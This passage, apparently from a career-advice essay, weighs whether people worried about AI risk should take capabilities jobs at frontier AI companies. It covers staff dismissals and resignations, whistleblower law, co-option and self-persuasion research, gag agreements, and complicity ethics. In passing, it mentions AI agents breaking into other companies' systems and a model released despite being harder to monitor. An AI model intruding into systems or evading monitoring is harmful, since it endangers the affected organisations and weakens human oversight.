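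People who dislike this influence describe it in similar terms. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates. The complaint is useful evidence because critics have no wish to flatter the researchers. But the source was also explaining why OpenAI had become a less dependable ally in Washington, and a staff revolt is a convenient explanation. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

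On 1 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. It told the news agency AFP that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Wall Street Journal named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and reported that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) repeats the allegation.

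All three had posted about AI risk in the preceding weeks. Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Korbak wrote about being unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy to be allowed to say so. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have dismissed quieter employees for the same conduct. OpenAI says staff may criticise the company in public but may not share its information with outsiders without permission. Even if that is so, the dismissals make disclosure riskier for a junior employee, who has smaller savings and less of a reputation to fall back on.

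Widespread worry among employees may be affecting releases, but it has not ended the development of stronger models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* and found that many staff at both companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, and others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

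### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic's pretraining team and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI. In his resignation post, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first".

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when he resigned, so he left with none of its shares. As he explained in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), employees have to stay for six months before any shares vest. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He resigned over where he thought the industry was heading, and he revealed no wrongdoing.

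In Hirschman's terms, his exit made it easier for others to use their voice, and two senior colleagues supported parts of what he wrote while keeping their jobs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more worried.

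Politicians also responded to Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development (Deutscher, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify on 5 October as the council considered its own AI bills, The Straits Times reported that day in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

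Someone who joins a frontier company and learns what it is doing will not necessarily have a large effect by leaving. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, but earlier warnings from people who had held more senior safety posts drew far less attention. Fortune (2026) compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical warning and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a letter that reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon resigned after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, when the public was readier to listen.

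Some of what followed was already under way. Representative Lori Trahan, who called on Congress to act after the resignation, had recently introduced a bill to regulate advanced models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly supported slowing development the day before Coxon's post. Coxon probably brought the issue to far more people, but nobody can say how many of the political responses would have happened anyway.

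In his appeal to other researchers, he asked whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Employees can do the latter without quitting, as Hubinger and Marks had just shown.

### Leaving to work on outside checks

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before publicly explaining why, and was about to join METR. Much like Coxon, Benton argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Many staff feel trapped because they must either take part in enormous harm or stop and be replaced by less conscientious people.

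A company could lose control of its AI systems without the public knowing, and Benton doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI development while they can't see what is happening. By examining companies from outside, METR can show that independent checks are possible. Benton also wants companies to disclose how fast capabilities are improving, report incidents and near-misses, and let outsiders assess whether they follow their own safety rules.

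Coxon and Benton used their inside experience differently when they left. Coxon's departure had its main effect within days and depended on an unusual amount of attention. Benton's should have its effect over years, through a job that requires knowledge of how companies test and oversee models. A safety researcher already has much of that knowledge. A capabilities researcher or an engineer who has run large evaluations might know enough for METR to want to hire them, but a salesperson probably would not.

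Each departure also removes a critic from the company. Benton's former colleagues on the safety team now have one fewer ally in internal arguments, and Anthropic's infrastructure team lost one when Shaya Zarkesh resigned that summer. Hirschman warned about this loss, but it is probably small when a junior capabilities employee leaves, since they had little influence on strategy.

### What the law protects

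A person who sees something dangerous can report it to a manager, a regulator, an outside expert or the press. The law protects some of these reports much better than others, and the protection depends on the person's job.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and can make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous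 internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This partly meets one of the requests in the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter.

Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone on an evaluation team clearly qualifies, but a pretraining engineer or a salesperson usually does not, even if they come across the same evidence.

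Those employees have to rely on more general laws. California protects any worker who tells the government or a manager about something they reasonably believe is illegal. That covers a false statement to a regulator, but much of what worries people about frontier AI is legal, including racing to build a system that nobody knows how to control. Federal law protects people who report suspected securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. That protection is becoming more useful as AI companies sell shares to the public, because they have to describe their risks to investors and can break the law by misleading them.

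Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The federal bill would protect people in any role who report serious AI dangers or security weaknesses, whether or not the company has broken another law.

Workers in Europe have somewhat broader rights. British law, which covers many Google DeepMind staff, protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law is being broken. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. British and EU law can also protect someone who goes to the press, but only under strict conditions, such as that the person first reported the problem to the authorities, who did not act.

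None of these laws gives an employee a general right to hand confidential information to a private evaluator such as METR. SB 53 doesn't list outside organisations among those who can receive a protected report. An employee who believes an outside expert needs to see something should talk to a lawyer first. US trade secret law protects confidential disclosures to a lawyer for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation of law.

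A person can say a lot without coming close to these limits. Coxon, for example, gave his opinion of the industry and described in general terms what working with the models is like, but he disclosed no secret documents.

### How much of the change staff caused

A company that changes its policy after staff complain may have done so for other reasons. OpenAI told Curi that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly capabilities advance. Sources close to the companies instead said that executives were adapting to a public backlash and to safety incidents, and that companies now expect some regulation and prefer to shape it. Either explanation could account for OpenAI's support for the Illinois and California bills without any pressure from researchers.

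Altman gave a technical reason for an earlier change, the safety practices OpenAI introduced in August after finding that its Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety. An executive would rather cite a principle than admit to giving in to staff, so his explanation doesn't settle why the company acted. But the employees who tested Astra and reported the result may have influenced the company more than any petition.

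The cancelled donation is better evidence of staff influence, because researchers had criticised a specific political group and Brockman then dropped a payment to that group. But if voters were turning against the AI industry, the group would have been a liability even without the researchers' criticism.

*Pacing the Frontier* is weak evidence that junior staff can influence their leaders, because many of the leaders signed it too. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The leaders may have been following their employees, or the employees may have felt free to sign because their bosses had. The paper's request for government help with coordination also suits a company that would like to slow down but fears falling behind.

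A simple formula separates the effect of pressure from the effect of everything else. Let p₁ be the chance that a company makes a certain change when staff press for it, and p₀ the chance that it makes the change anyway. If pressure never makes the change less likely, the probability that pressure was necessary, given that the change happened, is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Suppose a company has an 80% chance of making a change if staff protest and a 60% chance if they don't. Staff can then claim, on average, a quarter of the credit for changes that follow their protests.

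A junior employee's share of this influence is small. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a protest, and the resulting change delays very powerful AI by a year. If all 1,000 mattered equally, each would be responsible for a four-thousandth of the delay, or about 2.2 hours. That happens to equal the original estimate of how much an average researcher speeds up AI progress in one year of work. If 50 senior researchers instead had 90% of the influence, each of the other 950 people would be responsible for about 14 minutes.

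No staff protest has yet produced a delay close to a year. The junior employee's share of a one-month delay would be a little over one minute. The calculation leaves out protests that improve safeguards without slowing anything down, which could do more good than a short delay, and the rare person who sees a serious danger and reports it in time. But for most people in junior capabilities or product jobs, joining collective pressure would offset only a small part of the speedup from their own work.

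The balance is better for a senior researcher whom executives trust and can't easily replace. Someone taking a fallback job could become one, but probably only after several years. During those years, they would have to keep the views that made them want to change the company.

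## How the job can change a person's judgement

Anyone who spends years at a company changes some of their opinions, and often they should. An engineer who arrives convinced that models routinely deceive their operators, then reads thousands of transcripts without finding a case, has good reason to worry less about deception. Another engineer worries less without such evidence, because colleagues find the subject tiresome and the company's shares keep rising.

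The second engineer's change is an example of co-option, in which pay, colleagues and loyalty lead a person to serve the company's aims instead of the ones they arrived with. A change of mind counts as co-option if it came from such pressure, and as learning if it came from reasons the person would have accepted before taking the job. One specialist in an 80,000 Hours survey imagines someone who joins a company to build skills, befriends its researchers and comes to admire its models. This person eventually agrees that people exaggerate the risks, without having met any argument for this "that they would endorse from their starting point".

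Co-option is defined by the cause of a change, not its direction. Someone whose friends all work in AI safety is also under social pressure, and may stay worried for poor reasons. Pressure and evidence can also act together, because someone who wants reassurance looks harder for reassuring evidence and may find some that is true. Co-option can also change what people do without changing their beliefs. An employee may still think that AI could kill everyone but stop bringing it up.

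### The pressures

Someone who believes their job endangers the world will find it hard to think well of themselves unless they leave or come to believe the job is harmless. Leaving costs several hundred thousand dollars a year, which gives them a reason to change the belief instead. Experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, so the employee can always find a respectable argument for the convenient belief. They may also stay as frightened of AI as ever but decide that their own company is more careful than the others.

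A new employee also hears a biased sample of opinion. 80,000 Hours thinks most staff who praise their company's work are honest, but points out that they work there partly because they believe in its decisions. It thinks a new employee's views are unlikely to reverse completely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. A smaller shift is easier to miss, such as when someone who joined thinking the company was much too careless comes to think it is only slightly too careless. That can be enough to make staying seem reasonable.

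Shares that vest over several years make leaving expensive, and the cost can rise the longer a person stays. Suppose a company grants an engineer $1 million in shares on the first day, vesting evenly over four years, and adds an identical grant every year. Quitting would mean giving up $1 million on the first day and $2.5 million at the start of the fourth year. Because a pause in AI development could lower the share price, the engineer also has a financial reason to oppose a policy they may once have wanted. People who know they are staying for the money can still judge the company clearly, but it is more comfortable to believe they are staying for a nobler reason.

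Promotion gives people more to lose by objecting. Another surveyed specialist advises spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well, because criticism is far more powerful from a high performer. This is sensible, but it gives an ambitious person a reason to postpone every objection until after the next promotion. People who become managers also have to defend the company's plans to their teams and to applicants. Salespeople have to do much the same from their first week.

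Jobs also change gradually. Suppose an engineer joins to build testing tools that a safety team will share, and spends 80% of the week on them. Every quarter, a manager asks for another tenth of the week for an urgent product launch, and no request seems large enough to refuse. After a year and a half, the engineer spends only 20% of the week on the tools.

### Agreements not to criticise the company

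Companies can also restrict what people say through confidentiality agreements, which protect secrets, and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism even if it is true and reveals nothing secret.

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's secret agreements with departing staff banned them for life from criticising the company (quoted in Willison, 2024). She wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

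Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a post that *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, he said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. But according to Business Insider, Vox then published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave it wide powers. His signature shows that the terms were in documents that reached the top of the company, though it doesn't prove that he had read those passages. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the ban on criticism.

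Such agreements affect the judgement of people who still work at the company, because newcomers learn about its faults partly from those who quit. Before May 2024, an OpenAI employee who heard few complaints from former staff could easily have mistaken their silence for satisfaction.

Some staff at Google DeepMind still have contracts of this kind. In November 2026, researchers in Britain protested against a clause that *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes as a lifetime ban on criticising the company. According to *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* (The A.V. Club), Google says it doesn't plan to enforce the clause after people leave and has begun removing it from new contracts, but it hasn't changed the old ones. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling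 the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that one said its purpose, even if the company can't enforce it, is "to basically intimidate people".

Someone who joins DeepMind now should be free to criticise it after leaving, though they may face limits while they work there. British law also voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected report of danger, but much ordinary criticism of an AI company isn't protected.

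OpenAI now says its staff may criticise it in public, but the three researchers it dismissed in October believe it punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI's explanation was a loss of trust over "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He is quoted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who help AI whistleblowers and take the researchers' side. But if Balesni's account is right, other employees may conclude that outside contacts endanger their jobs, whatever their contracts permit.

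Anthropic's terms evidently allow some criticism, since Jacob Coxon, Shaya Zarkesh and Joe Benton all criticised the company or its industry after leaving. Before accepting an offer from any of the three companies, an applicant should ask for the equity plan and the standard exit agreement as well as the employment contract, because OpenAI's power over vested shares came partly from a holding company's documents, which a new engineer would have had little reason to read. Whistleblower law is a poor substitute for good terms; for example, late amendments to California's new AI safety law narrowed the group it protects, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

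### Experiments on self-serving belief

Economists have studied self-serving belief by paying people to give advice. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy and colleagues asked participants to recommend one of two investments to somebody else, and offered a commission for recommending one of them. Some advisers learned about the commission before they looked at the investments, and others only afterwards. Both groups had the same reason to lie, but the advisers who knew about the commission first found it easier to persuade themselves that the client would prefer the investment that earned it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which reviews such experiments, reports a gap of 34 percentage points between the groups among 900 online participants.

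The same review covers an experiment by Chen and Gesche, who also looked at what advisers bought for themselves. Advisers with a commission for recommending an asset were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it than advisers without one. The commission gave them no reason to buy it themselves unless they had come to believe their own advice. The experiment had only 99 participants, so the figure is imprecise.

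Higher pay doesn't always change beliefs more. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith had students do a boring task and paid some of them to tell another person that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than unpaid students did, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was enough to justify the lie, while students paid $1 had to persuade themselves that they had told the truth. By analogy, an employee who admits to working for the savings and training may have less need to believe in the company than one who joined for its mission.

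Schwardmann and colleagues tested self-persuasion outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions. The organisers assign debaters to a side at random, so any systematic difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries, who had 15 minutes to prepare and couldn't look anything up. Just before speaking, the debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true, with prizes for accuracy. In a debate on free movement in the European Union, for example, one statement was about the share of British people who thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country.

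Debaters on the two sides gave estimates that differed by about 7 percentage points, with each side favouring the facts that helped its case. They also rated their own side about 6 points more likely to win in other rooms, where they weren't speaking. But the side they had to argue made no clear difference to how they divided money between charities. If employees are similar, their beliefs about the facts, such as how careful the company is, may change before their values do.

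An hour of debate barely helped, although debaters could list more arguments for the other side afterward. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points, but the gap in confidence widened to about 8. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters distorted the facts less but were just as prone to overrate their own side's chances.

The effects were about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. A 7-point gap means that each side moved about 3.5 points from a neutral view. A shift that size would rarely change a career decision. Someone who thought it 70% likely that their job does harm would still think it 66.5% likely afterwards. If such shifts added up, it would take six to bring the estimate below 50%. The debating study can't show whether they add up, because it followed people only for days.

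Frontier employees argue for one side for years and may have millions of dollars at stake, so there is reason to expect a larger effect on them than on debaters. But employees also see far more evidence, which limits what they can persuade themselves of. For example, they would find it hard to believe that models are easy to control in a year when AI agents have broken into other companies' systems. The laboratory figures are also probably too high. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals favour large effects, and researchers who exactly repeated a well-known bargaining experiment found about half the original effect.

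### What people inside the companies report

The specialist who recommends junior technical jobs reports that people who work on capabilities "systematically have or develop" the view that aligning AI will be fairly easy, and guesses that motivated reasoning and social conformity explain much of this. The job may not always have caused the view, because people who already held it would have had fewer doubts about joining. The other specialist's story of someone who drifts into dismissing AI risk is a prediction, not a known case. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people for their views and received 11 replies, all written before the events of 2026.

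Since then, many employees have voiced grave concern while keeping their jobs. More than a thousand signed the July petition about automated AI research, and several senior safety researchers have said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Employees have also objected to military uses of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 600 people at Google signed a letter against its military AI contract. At DeepMind, 98% of the union members who voted backed a campaign to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI, though union members are more likely than their colleagues to object.

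Some people keep their convictions but still change nothing. *Why I left Google DeepMind* is a former employee's account of sending a proposal on the military use of AI to the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Nothing had come of it by the time Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, and the employee left.

Neither kind of evidence separates the effect of the job from the effect of who chooses to join. Suppose one company hires 100 people, 20 of whom worry about AI catastrophe, and nobody changes their mind. Another hires 100 people, 60 of whom worry, and 40 of those stop worrying because of social pressure. Two years later, each company has 20 worried employees, who might sign the same letters, even though the second company has co-opted two-thirds of the worried people it hired. Resignations can also make a company's staff seem less worried over time,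 because the worried employees leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

Public concern also shows only what people believe. An employee who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction and spends the week making pretraining cheaper may be right that the work helps a careful company to lead, but they may also have adopted that belief because it allowed them to stay. A training programme could learn more by asking its fellows' views before they apply for jobs and every year afterwards, then comparing those who joined a frontier company with those who narrowly missed an offer.

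### Lending the company a good name

Critics of the companies also use "co-option" to describe something that can happen to a person whose views never change. When regulators, journalists or applicants ask whether a company is responsible, it can point to employees who are known to fear AI. Their presence suggests that someone careful is watching, even if they have no say in what the company builds.

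A company's conduct can be very different from what a good reputation suggests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models and has said he wants to prevent a "race into unmonitorability". Two days later, according to Koch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor.

A good reputation also helps with recruitment. If a researcher's example persuades one equally productive person to join a capabilities team instead of working outside AI, the researcher's effect on the pace of progress doubles. But if the recruit fills a safety post that would otherwise have stayed empty, the example does good.

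The main reply is that worried employees influence their colleagues too. People in a group tend to converge in their beliefs, so each person who takes the danger seriously moves the others slightly towards that view. Colleagues may also find it harder to dismiss the fears of a pretraining engineer than those of someone whose job is to think about risk. One surveyed specialist thinks safety researchers do much of their good by influencing norms and organisations, and wants people who care about AI risk spread throughout the companies. An employee who lends the company credibility can also withdraw it by resigning, as Coxon did.

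For most fallback jobs, this kind of co-option is a minor concern, because nobody cites an unknown engineer or salesperson as proof that a company is safe. People in these jobs mostly influence those they know, such as friends from an AI safety course who are considering similar offers. They can limit the harm by telling those friends plainly that they do capabilities or product work and took the job because no safety team would hire them.

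### Safeguards

Advisers recommend several ways to resist these pressures, but nobody appears to have tested them on employees of AI companies. One of the surveyed specialists leans towards taking a capabilities role to build skills, but only for people who keep friends who worry about AI risk and keep reading new work on it. 80,000 Hours adds that employees should talk to some people whose incomes don't depend on the company's success.

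In the debating study, an hour of opposing arguments barely moved people who had just defended a side, which is a reason not to expect too much from outside friends. The debaters' ordinary political differences, which they weren't there to defend, did narrow during the debates, so outside friends may help most when an employee doesn't have to justify the company to them. The dismissals at OpenAI make some of these friendships riskier, so an employee should know exactly what they may discuss before meeting people from safety organisations outside the company.

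Savings make it possible to leave if spending stays low. Someone who takes home $200,000 a year and spends $60,000 saves enough each year to live on for another 28 months. If their spending rises to $160,000, a year's savings last only three months. Even with savings, a person who quits loses their unvested shares, so it helps to budget as if those shares were worth nothing.

Written conditions for leaving the job work best if the person writes them before accepting it, and ideally before learning exactly what it pays. In the investment experiment, advisers who looked at the options before learning about the commission were less biased. *Mis-Nudging Morality* cites that result as evidence that changing the order of information can reduce self-serving behaviour, but warns that not all such measures work.

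The conditions for leaving should be specific enough for somebody else to check. "I will leave if I haven't moved to a safety team by March 2029" is much harder to reinterpret than "I will leave if the company becomes irresponsible". The person should also write down what evidence would justify worrying less about AI. If they later worry less and none of that evidence has appeared, pressure is a likely explanation, though they may have learned something they couldn't have foreseen. It is worth giving a friend a copy of the conditions, because private promises are easy to break and frontier companies have weakened even published commitments to pause.

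That friend could also take part in a yearly review, with one or two others who have no stake in the company. In the debating study, the judges predicted that debaters would come to believe their own side, so outsiders can anticipate this bias. Finding reviewers without a stake is harder than it sounds, because the AI safety field has close ties to the companies. For example, 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

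Reviewers also depend on what the employee tells them, so they should ask for facts. They can ask roughly how the employee divides the working week, how much money they would lose by leaving, when they last objected to something at work, and whether they would accept the job today if it were a new offer. An employee can usually answer all of these questions without revealing company secrets.

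## Whether it is permissible to do harmful work for a greater good

Suppose someone has done all they can to avoid fooling themselves and still concludes that a capabilities job would do some harm, but that the safety work it leads to would do more good. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would say this person should take the job unless they have a better option. Most other moral theories limit the harm a person may do for the sake of good results, and under some of them people are responsible for whatever they knowingly take part in.

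### George the chemist

The best-known objection to the consequentialist answer comes from Bernard Williams (1973). In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, he imagines George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find work. George's health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which strains them all and harms the children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who would push the research faster.

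Utilitarians, the consequentialists who count only well-being, would say George should obviously accept, since his family gains and the weapons advance more slowly. Williams disagrees, and he also objects to their reasoning. They hold George responsible for whatever the other man does if George refuses, just as if George had done it himself. Williams calls this negative responsibility. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for our own actions.

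Williams explains why with his integrity objection. He distinguishes tastes, which we can reasonably give up when other people's needs are greater, from commitments, such as a cause around which someone has built their life, which guide a person's actions. Utilitarianism requires George to treat his opposition to weapons as one satisfaction among many, and to set it aside because a more zealous chemist would take the job if he refused. Williams thinks this cuts George off from the convictions behind his actions, and so attacks his integrity.

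Williams's point isn't that George would feel miserable in the job, because if accepting really were best, a utilitarian would have to regard George's guilt as irrational and give it little or no weight. Williams also doesn't think that people must always refuse to do terrible things. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot.

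Jonathan Glover (1975) gives a consequentialist reply in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He argues that a person who refuses in order to keep a clear conscience usually leaves others worse off. He also argues that people can overrule a strong moral feeling without losing their identity. For example, someone who is revolted by animal experiments may consider their medical benefits and decide that the first reaction was too strong.

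Glover adds that we can admire a person and still think they chose wrongly. If Jim can't bring himself to shoot, he has a fine trait that is too strong on this occasion. If he says he has read Williams and must keep his integrity even if nineteen people die, he cares too much about his own virtue. Williams replied in a later essay that people with integrity don't act for the sake of integrity. George is thinking about the weapons rather than himself, so he isn't being vain, but his motive doesn't help the people the weapons might kill.

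Elizabeth Ashford gives a different reply in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality* (2000). She argues that any plausible moral theory sometimes requires people to set aside their deepest commitments in an emergency, and that the world currently contains many emergencies. People who think AI could soon kill everyone presumably believe they are in one.

### How a capabilities job differs from George's

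Someone rejected by every safety team is in a similar position to George, though the cases differ in important ways. Like George, they need work, worry about what the employer is building, and hear that someone less worried will take the job if they don't.

| | George | Someone with a capabilities offer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the work harmful? | George is sure of it, and the older chemist has doubts of his own | Informed people disagree, and the answer may depend on the company |
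| What does it produce? | Weapons | Models that also help with medicine, education and programming |
| What happens if they accept? | The research slows down | The research probably speeds up |
| Do they plan to leave? | No | Yes, for safety work |
| What else could they do? | Very little | Usually other well-paid work |

The plan to leave after two years matters most to the integrity objection. If a person's deepest commitment is to making AI safe, two years of capabilities work can be part of that commitment, whereas weapons research could hardly be part of George's opposition to weapons. The plan doesn't help someone who believes that nobody should be building frontier AI systems yet, because they would still spend two years doing what they object to.

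In other ways, the capabilities job is harder to defend than George's. The best argument for George taking his job is that he would hold the research back. Someone who hopes to move to a safety team can't use that argument, because they have to impress the company. Glover considers a scientist who takes the weapons job and works as slowly as possible without being fired. He thinks so much continuous deceit is hard to justify, partly because it is hard to confine to one part of a life.

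George also needs the money more. One specialist whom 80,000 Hours surveyed recommends taking an AI job at a company that doesn't push the frontier instead. The specialist thinks it is unacceptable by any moral standard to publish capabilities advances or stir up excitement about them while nobody has a plan for surviving AGI.

### Small contributions to a large harm

An engineer who is one of several thousand may say that their own work makes no real difference. Glover tests this excuse with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later they return with troubled consciences, and this time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit did a hundredth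 of the harm to each of 100 villagers, which adds up to one whole lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

The principle covers harms that come in degrees. It doesn't cover elections, where a vote either decides the result or changes nothing. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, deals with harms that have such a threshold. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who buys one has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order that makes 25 more chickens suffer, so

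expected harm = 1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken.

The customer should therefore count the purchase as harming one chicken, although it will most likely harm none. Kagan rejects the simpler method of dividing the total harm equally among everyone, because someone can belong to a group that does harm without their own act doing any.

Work at a frontier AI company can do both kinds of harm. It moves the date of very powerful AI by a small amount, and whether that date falls before or after people have learned to control such AI may be a matter of all or nothing. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people rises by 2 percentage points for each year sooner that very powerful AI arrives. On the original estimate, a year's work by an average researcher brings it forward by 2.2 hours, or 0.00025 years. That raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 200,000, and

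expected deaths = 1/200,000 × 8 billion = 40,000.

The 2 points are invented, and the result changes in proportion to them. The year's work will very probably kill nobody. But one safety researcher also changes the odds of catastrophe only slightly, so someone who ignores the risk because it is so unlikely to matter should also ignore most of the good they hope to do later.

Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises two objections to this way of reasoning: a single act sometimes has no chance of making a difference, and sometimes the chance is so small that the act makes no difference for practical purposes. She relies on Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, for the second objection. Someone who knows how much slack a supply chain has may have good reason to think one purchase is far less likely to trigger an order than the average suggests.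 Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, adds that some collective problems have no triggers, and that expected value can't settle those that involve infinities.

AI companies also have slack. If a finished model waits three weeks for safety tests or a launch date, finishing the research two hours sooner may change nothing. But employees have little reason to estimate their own effect as far below the average unless they know their work will fall into such a gap. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, defends the consequentialist view on similar grounds. It argues that the expected harm is much the same whether many contributions each make a small difference or a few of them trigger a large one. For a pretraining engineer, this reply seems stronger than Nefsky's objections. A designer polishing a feature that customers barely notice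 can more plausibly claim to have no effect.

Nefsky also thinks the problem remains under other moral theories, such as Kant's. If one person's refusal would change nothing, any theory on which the act is wrong because of the harm people do together still has to explain why that person should refuse.

### Complicity

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) tries to explain this. Hundreds of Allied bombers set Dresden on fire in February 1945, and any one crew could have stayed at home without making the firestorm noticeably smaller. Kutz still holds the crews accountable because each intended to do its part in the raid. He calls this a participatory intention, and argues that people who have one are accountable for what their group does, even if they don't want the harm.

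By this standard, a pretraining engineer clearly takes part in building more powerful AI. Taking the job only to learn is no defence, because they plan to learn by doing their part. The verdict on a product designer depends on how we describe the shared project. If the project is to sell a useful app, the designer has little to answer for. If it is to build AGI, as frontier companies openly aim to do, the designer takes part in that too. But so does a safety researcher who helps prepare the same model for release, and we can't determine from Kutz's principle alone how much less they have to answer for.

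Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the accomplice acts, how much they contribute, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

| Criterion | Pretraining engineer | Product designer |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | Possibly extreme, but disputed | The same |
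| Freedom and knowledge | High: has other options and sees what the models can do | High, though they may know less about the models |
| Contribution | Direct, and hard to replace if very skilled | Indirect, through revenue, and usually easier to replace |
| Shared purpose | Strong if they want the company to win the race, weak if they are there to learn | Usually weak |

The designer is therefore usually less complicit than the engineer, though someone who brings in unusually large sums could contribute as much to the danger as a researcher. The safety researcher contributes less to it than the designer or the engineer and is there to reduce it.

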